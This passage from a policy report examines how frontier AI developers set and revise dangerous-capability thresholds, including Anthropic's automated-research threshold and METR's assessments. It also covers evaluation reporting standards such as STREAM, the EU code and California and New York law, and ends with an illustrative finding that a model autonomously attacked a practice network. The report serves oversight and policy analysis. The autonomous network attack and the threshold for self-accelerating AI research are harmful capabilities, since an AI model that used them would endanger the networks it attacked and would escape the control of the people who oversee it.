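| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra argues that the threshold appears to have been crossed |
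| 9 November | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

As Zinner notes, the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's progress. METR and Cotra don't contradict each other either, because METR was judging the situation in July and Cotra was writing in November. In July, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

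Anthropic thus agreed with Cotra that the threshold had been met, but did not agree that existing models showed this. It did not name any future models or give an amount of acceleration or a date, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen. Outsiders therefore can't check the determination now, and may not be able to tell later whether the expectation was wrong. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and would publish more. The 10 November filing gave the conclusion without the analysis that McCandlish had promised five days earlier.

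Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, progress rises with the square root of labour:

$$\text{research progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}.$$

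Cotra estimated that two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour with the same computing power. She raised the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and called it very uncertain. When METR assessed OpenAI, it used a speed-up of more than ten as one of its two danger signs. If Cotra's estimate is right, researchers at another company were close to that level about six months after METR's finding expired.

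### How triggers fail

Vague words like "many", "significantly" and "plausible", which all appear in the thresholds above, let a developer decide after seeing the results whether a threshold has been met. A number leaves less room for this, but still leaves some. Anthropic's "double", for example, left the baseline open to argument.

A model can also reach a test's maximum score before it reaches the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test was too easy to measure how capable the model was. Anthropic's tests for ruling out automated research had already stopped being useful for the same reason. On METR's old suite, even a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any real agent on every task would have scored only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without tasks that METR suspected were faulty. METR could barely have confirmed a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes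 with that suite, so it would have needed harder tasks to tell whether its worst case had come true.

Developers sometimes revise a threshold as their models approach it. The change log in Anthropic's policy records several such revisions. The company once planned to require stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, it downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the ability at that level was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. The same edition added a threshold for AI research, which the company split in two in March 2025 and revised again in April and July 2026.

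The July revision settled whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research while other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold, which "has proven difficult to operationalize", was supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The reason is sensible, but the revision made the threshold harder to meet. The change took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which METR later thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold. Readers can judge such changes only because Anthropic publishes a log of them. A developer could also report the result under both the old and new wording for a year after each change.

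Even a clear threshold does little if the response to crossing it is optional. Under the 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. The current edition separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plans for the research threshold include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It promises to delay development "as needed" mainly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for safety.

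Anthropic's commitment to external review is firmer. It must obtain one when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. In November, the company said that its overall progress met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 did not, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to a report on that model. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The ambiguity is less serious because Anthropic's plans for the threshold include an external review anyway.

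When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was "evaluating the implications". A trigger is supposed to specify much of the response in advance. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces. The delay is a substantial response, but he said it was for better security and alignment and didn't mention the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the company would have delayed pretraining if it hadn't met the threshold.

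### Why developers keep discretion

Anthropic's strongest argument for discretion is that a test chosen a year ahead may miss a new danger or set off a false alarm, and that the most accurate tests change often. Anthropic also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, so it changed the interval to six months. It found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to show, such as that a well-funded group could not reliably get around the safeguards.

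Anthropic argues for discretion over its response because of competition. If one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. This could well be true, but any company can make the same argument, and if all of them act on it, nobody stops. Anthropic acknowledges this collective action problem and thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers.

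GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't keep. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company might break an unconditional promise to pause under commercial pressure, but outsiders would know it had, whereas they can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to do only what seems appropriate.

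The case for flexible tests is stronger than the case for flexible responses. A developer could choose its tests freely but promise to announce a crossed threshold within a week, name the person who made the decision, and hold back larger training runs until an outside reviewer had reported. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works in a similar way for single experiments. Stopping a whole training programme would be far more expensive, especially after a false alarm, so developers would probably want a short, fixed deadline for the review.

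## What reporting standards and laws require, and how far reports comply

Developers have reasons to keep some discretion over how they respond to a dangerous result, but those reasons apply much less to how they report it, because describing a test fully doesn't commit a company to delaying anything. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for evaluation reports, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some of these reports. The standards are detailed but voluntary, and the laws mostly let developers decide how to describe uncertainty.

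### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Eight people wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question |
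| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, how graders mark answers, how far graders agree |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and budget |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
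| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest, and no points otherwise. Graders score the first five groups of criteria separately for each test and the last group once for the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 23 criteria apply to a test with automated grading and a human baseline.

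Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, so they get none for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The authors think outsiders can't properly scrutinize a report unless it earns full points throughout. But full points don't show that a model is safe or a test is good. A report on a badly designed test can earn them if it lets readers see the flaws.

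The minimum for reporting uncertainty is a confidence interval or similar measure for each main score. For full credit, the developer must also state the number of runs. In the model answer, an invented AI model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, which is about what variation between the runs alone would produce. Another sample answer describes a 48-question test. If the score comes from that test, and each question is either right or wrong, the choice of questions alone would give a margin of about 14 points either way. A developer could therefore earn full credit with an interval that leaves out the larger source of error. The next version of the standard could fix this by requiring developers to state what each interval covers.

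STREAM also requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. In its sample answer, the developer told the UK and US government institutes before testing that it would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions were met. The conditions included beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and letting testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Readers can compare the results with the five conditions to see how close the model came to a higher rating.

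For full credit, the developer must state whether it registered the conditions in advance. Read literally, this gives full credit to a developer that says it did not. The conditions concern results the developer already has, so they aren't triggers for a later change. A separate criterion requires a forecast of how much the model could improve within three to six months through better tools and prompting, and a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach a threshold. Neither criterion requires the developer to say how it would respond.

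Developers must report notable disagreements over the results or state that there were none. In the sample text, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, each for a different reason. A panel of three outside experts supports the majority by two votes to one, and the company keeps its rating but brings forward the next evaluation. The standard also requires developers to report a test's main limitations, but not to name a further test that would resolve them.

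### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard. The developers published these reports before the standard existed, so the study measures how closely their reporting practices already matched it, rather than whether they kept a commitment to follow it.

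For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the differences and voted on the few they could not resolve. Only one person did the first scoring of the Gemini report because time was short. The researchers sent their scores to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

No report came close to meeting all the applicable criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 for one laboratory-protocol test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

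Reed and colleagues also combined the best scores that any of the reports achieved on each criterion. A report with those scores would fully meet eight criteria, partly meet eight and fail seven, for 12 points out of 23. Each company would therefore have scored considerably higher by copying the others' best practices, but would still have missed almost half the points.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used versions of the same virology test, in which models look for mistakes in laboratory work. None of them reported both confidence intervals for the model scores and human scores, and a reader needed both to judge whether a model had really beaten the experts. Google left out the human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the intervals.

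In a comparison of Google's results with published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it was.

A small detail of method can greatly affect an evaluation's results. In OpenAI's evaluation, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where they had to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden real progress. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but it could not have fully explained the difference because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

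Three omissions stood out because none of the reports avoided them:

- None included a sample question. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether they tested recall of facts or planning.
- None fully described the elicitation, so readers couldn't judge whether a better setup would have raised the scores.
- None stated concretely what combination of results would have changed the conclusion.

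The last omission matters most when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine. If a model passed the thresholds on two tests out of five, readers could not tell how close it was to a higher rating. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for its own use. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so at least one developer had not fully corrected the omission after 18 months.

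Developers may reply that they weigh all the evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers register an indicative list of worrying results without promising to be bound by it. This seems a fair compromise, since a company that later departed from its list would only have to explain why.

Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Other developers had published less, or nothing. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

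### Wider surveys of published evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looked at the context of evaluations, such as who the evaluators were, what access they had and who paid them, rather than at test design. It scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on nine components, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations, averaging 1.30. They averaged 0.35 on evaluators' access and resources, and only 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid.

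Even the score for limitations needs some caution, because while eight reports discussed limitations comprehensively, ten did so minimally, often without connecting them to particular choices of method. Practice also varied within companies. Four Google documents had average scores of 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so the company could evidently report more fully than it usually did.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger survey, which used software built to collect published results and flag missing information. The survey covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, mostly from general capability tests. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length.

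For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained about 17% of them on average. No entries for tests of AI agents recorded the limits on the agent's time or resources, although results can depend heavily on them.

These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. The software draws on databases, leaderboards and volunteer contributions, so it can miss a setting that a developer described in the text of a system card. But a reader comparing 20 models is also likely to miss it, because few would search 20 long documents.

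Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 52% of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The comparison ignores sampling error, so chance probably explains some of the gaps. Others may come from different prompts or harnesses, and the missing settings make it hard to tell which.

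### What the other proposals add

The other proposals cover parts of the problem. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results, with the benchmark, measure and prompting method beside each score. The summary has no dedicated field for uncertainty, and the sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, lists a score of 61.3 on a general knowledge test without a margin of error. The paper's main contribution here is a procedure for challenging a claim, in which the developer would name a responsible team, publish deadlines for its replies, and correct the report or test again if the challenge succeeded.

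Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators state "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make their findings out of date. Their examples are substantial further training, a change in the system's components and a change in how people use it. Evaluators would also state whether they plan to repeat the test, and when or under what conditions. These proposals come closer to a trigger than anything in STREAM, although people could disagree about what counts as "substantial".

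Government bodies have concentrated on measurement. NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The international network's guide for outside evaluators builds on that draft but does not cover how to interpret results. ISED's post for the network goes further by recommending confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, instead sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard.

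| Proposal | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Triggers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Interval or similar measure, number of runs | Notable disagreements and how the developer handled them | Results that would have changed the conclusion, forecast for later models | Main limitations of each test |
| Staufer and colleagues | Assumptions and limitations | Independent review, a way to submit corrections | Changes that make findings obsolete, plans to repeat the test | Limitations |
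| Dhar and colleagues | No dedicated field | Outside risk assessments, a procedure for challenges | A successful challenge leads to a correction or new test | Optional footnotes |
| Reuel and colleagues | Flags for missing test settings | Flags for scores that differ between organizations | Optional note that a model or benchmark is out of date | List of missing information |
| International network (ISED, UK AISI) | Intervals for almost all evaluations | Conflicts of interest | Clear purpose before testing | Limitations and unknowns |

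A developer could combine the best parts of these proposals by following STREAM and adding obsolescence criteria and a procedure for challenges. It would also have to state how it would respond to each trigger and which test would settle each open question, since none of them clearly requires either.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them. Dhar and colleagues suggest that evaluation reports should help document that developers have done so. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter must send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

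The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. For example, a listed condition may have come true, the model may have gained new tools, a serious incident may have occurred, or a better testing method may have become available. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as the model not having changed.

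Of the rules described here, this comes closest to a legal trigger, because a stated condition leads to a required response. But developers don't have to attach a number to the condition. "A large improvement in the model's ability to work alone" would arguably satisfy the code, though a regulator could enforce "a time horizon above 13 hours" much more easily. The public also can't check most of this, because the full report goes to the AI Office. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks.

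NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Outsiders could probably reproduce few published results because settings are missing from the public record, though the AI Office may receive details that the public doesn't.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to report confidence intervals or the conditions that would change a conclusion. A developer that removes information from what it publishes must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full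 text for five years.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrote "no notable disagreements arose" when half its safety team had objected could be taking a legal risk. The ban may encourage vaguer wording, since "very low" is harder to prove false than "below 1%".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets duties similar to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline would help regulators learn sooner that an earlier finding may no longer hold.

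### What developers can safely disclose

Some details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, divides information about biological evaluations into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Main findings, general methods, how evaluators calculated results, limitations, a harmless sample question |
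| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

Most of what readers need to know about uncertainty belongs in the first tier. Publishing a confidence interval, or reporting that two of six reviewers disagreed, doesn't help an attacker. The tiers also weaken security as an excuse for the gaps in the 2025 reports. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing a sample question from each benchmark, with dangerous details removed, and none of the three reports included one.

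Triggers and open questions need more care. "We did not test whether the model can modify this particular virus" might suggest a misuse to someone. The developer could instead write that it left one group of viruses untested, tell a government institute which group, and ask the institute to state publicly whether the gap affects the conclusion. STREAM gives credit for this kind of arrangement.

Many experts in the forum wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement to put these methods in the first tier. The brief suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation. That number helps a little, but 500 hours with a poor harness may reveal less about a model's capabilities than 50 hours with a good one.

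The brief also allows the tier to depend on the result. If a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators may publish only its overall risk level. Some experts would require more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be dangerous. Both positions are sensible, but if developers who follow both publish details only when the news is good, a reader can guess that a missing section means bad news. A developer can avoid this by deciding before the test which categories of detail to withhold regardless of the result.

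Few redactions in evaluation reports need to be permanent. The brief suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### Cost and box-ticking

Safety teams often write their reports under pressure to release a model, and a long checklist takes time away from testing. STREAM gives sample answers for every criterion and finds that developers can meet many of them in a few sentences. It also provides a three-page template and suggests that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best.

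Running an experiment costs more than describing it, so a developer that has already run one saves very little by leaving out its sample size. In one sample answer, 15 experts get up to eight hours each to take a test, at $200 an hour, which could cost $24,000 before bonuses and recruitment. The standard doesn't require this expense, because a developer can explain why it has no human baseline and offer another comparison.

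Reuel and colleagues are more skeptical of forms, few of which evaluators have widely adopted. Their software instead fills in the fields from published data. This saves work, but someone still has to write down what would have changed the conclusion, because the software can only collect what has already been published. In their survey, the field for a link to a plan registered before the test was empty for every benchmark.

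Box-ticking is harder to prevent. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting requirements may encourage gaming, and members of the international network have not agreed on how flexible a template should be. STREAM tries to prevent box-ticking by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, a report has to describe the question writers' expertise, not just "how the test was developed".

Concrete questions work well for facts such as the number of runs but less well for disagreements, because a company can write that none arose and outsiders usually can't check. Evaluators with access to staff, as METR had at Anthropic, could ask them about disagreements. A developer could also let each member of the evaluation team privately record a view before the meeting that settles the rating, then publish the count. This would take each person a few minutes and make it much harder to falsely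 report that nobody disagreed.

A total score encourages developers to pursue easy points. A developer could earn two points for describing its grading software and forgo the one point for stating the conditions that would have changed its conclusion. Readers should therefore look at which criteria a report failed before they look at its total.

### A cyber finding with all four statements

The statement below was written for this report as an illustration and rewords UK AISI's May 2026 finding on the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. The scores, the number of steps and the 20-hour estimate are UK AISI's, and the interval is calculated from the scores. Everything else is invented, including the transcript review, the reviewers' opinions, the lack of defenders and the planned test.

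> The model can carry out a complete attack on an undefended practice network without human help. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (95% confidence interval 26% to 88%) at a 32-step attack that we estimate would take a person 20 hours. An earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10, and chance could explain the difference. We have high confidence that the model has this ability, because we read the transcripts of all six successes and found no cheating. We have low confidence about how it would perform against a real company, because we used only two practice networks, both undefended. Our six reviewers agree on these results but not on what they imply. Four think the model could defeat ordinary company defenses at least some of the time, while two think it would set off alarms too early in the attack. By 31 August, we will run ten attempts on a copy of the network with standard monitoring software.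 If at least three succeed before the software detects them, we will report that the model can attack defended networks, and within a week we will advise the developer to limit its cyber abilities to approved users. If fewer than three succeed, our present finding will stand for three months, or until the developer changes the model's training or tools. We do not know how much more computing power would help, because we tested only one amount. More could raise the success rate and strengthen the case for limits, and we could test this by repeating the ten attempts with five times as much. We have withheld the flaws that the model used, but none of our conclusions depends on those details.

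With a threshold of three successes, a model that beats the monitoring software half the time would have about a 5% chance of falling short, and one that beats it 10% of the time would have about a 7% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. An evaluator who considered a 10% success rate dangerous would need more attempts or a lower threshold.

The full statement is too long for a news story or a minister's briefing, so the evaluators could put a shorter version at the top: "The model broke into an undefended practice network in six of ten attempts. We don't yet know whether it could break into a defended one, and we will test this by 31 August."
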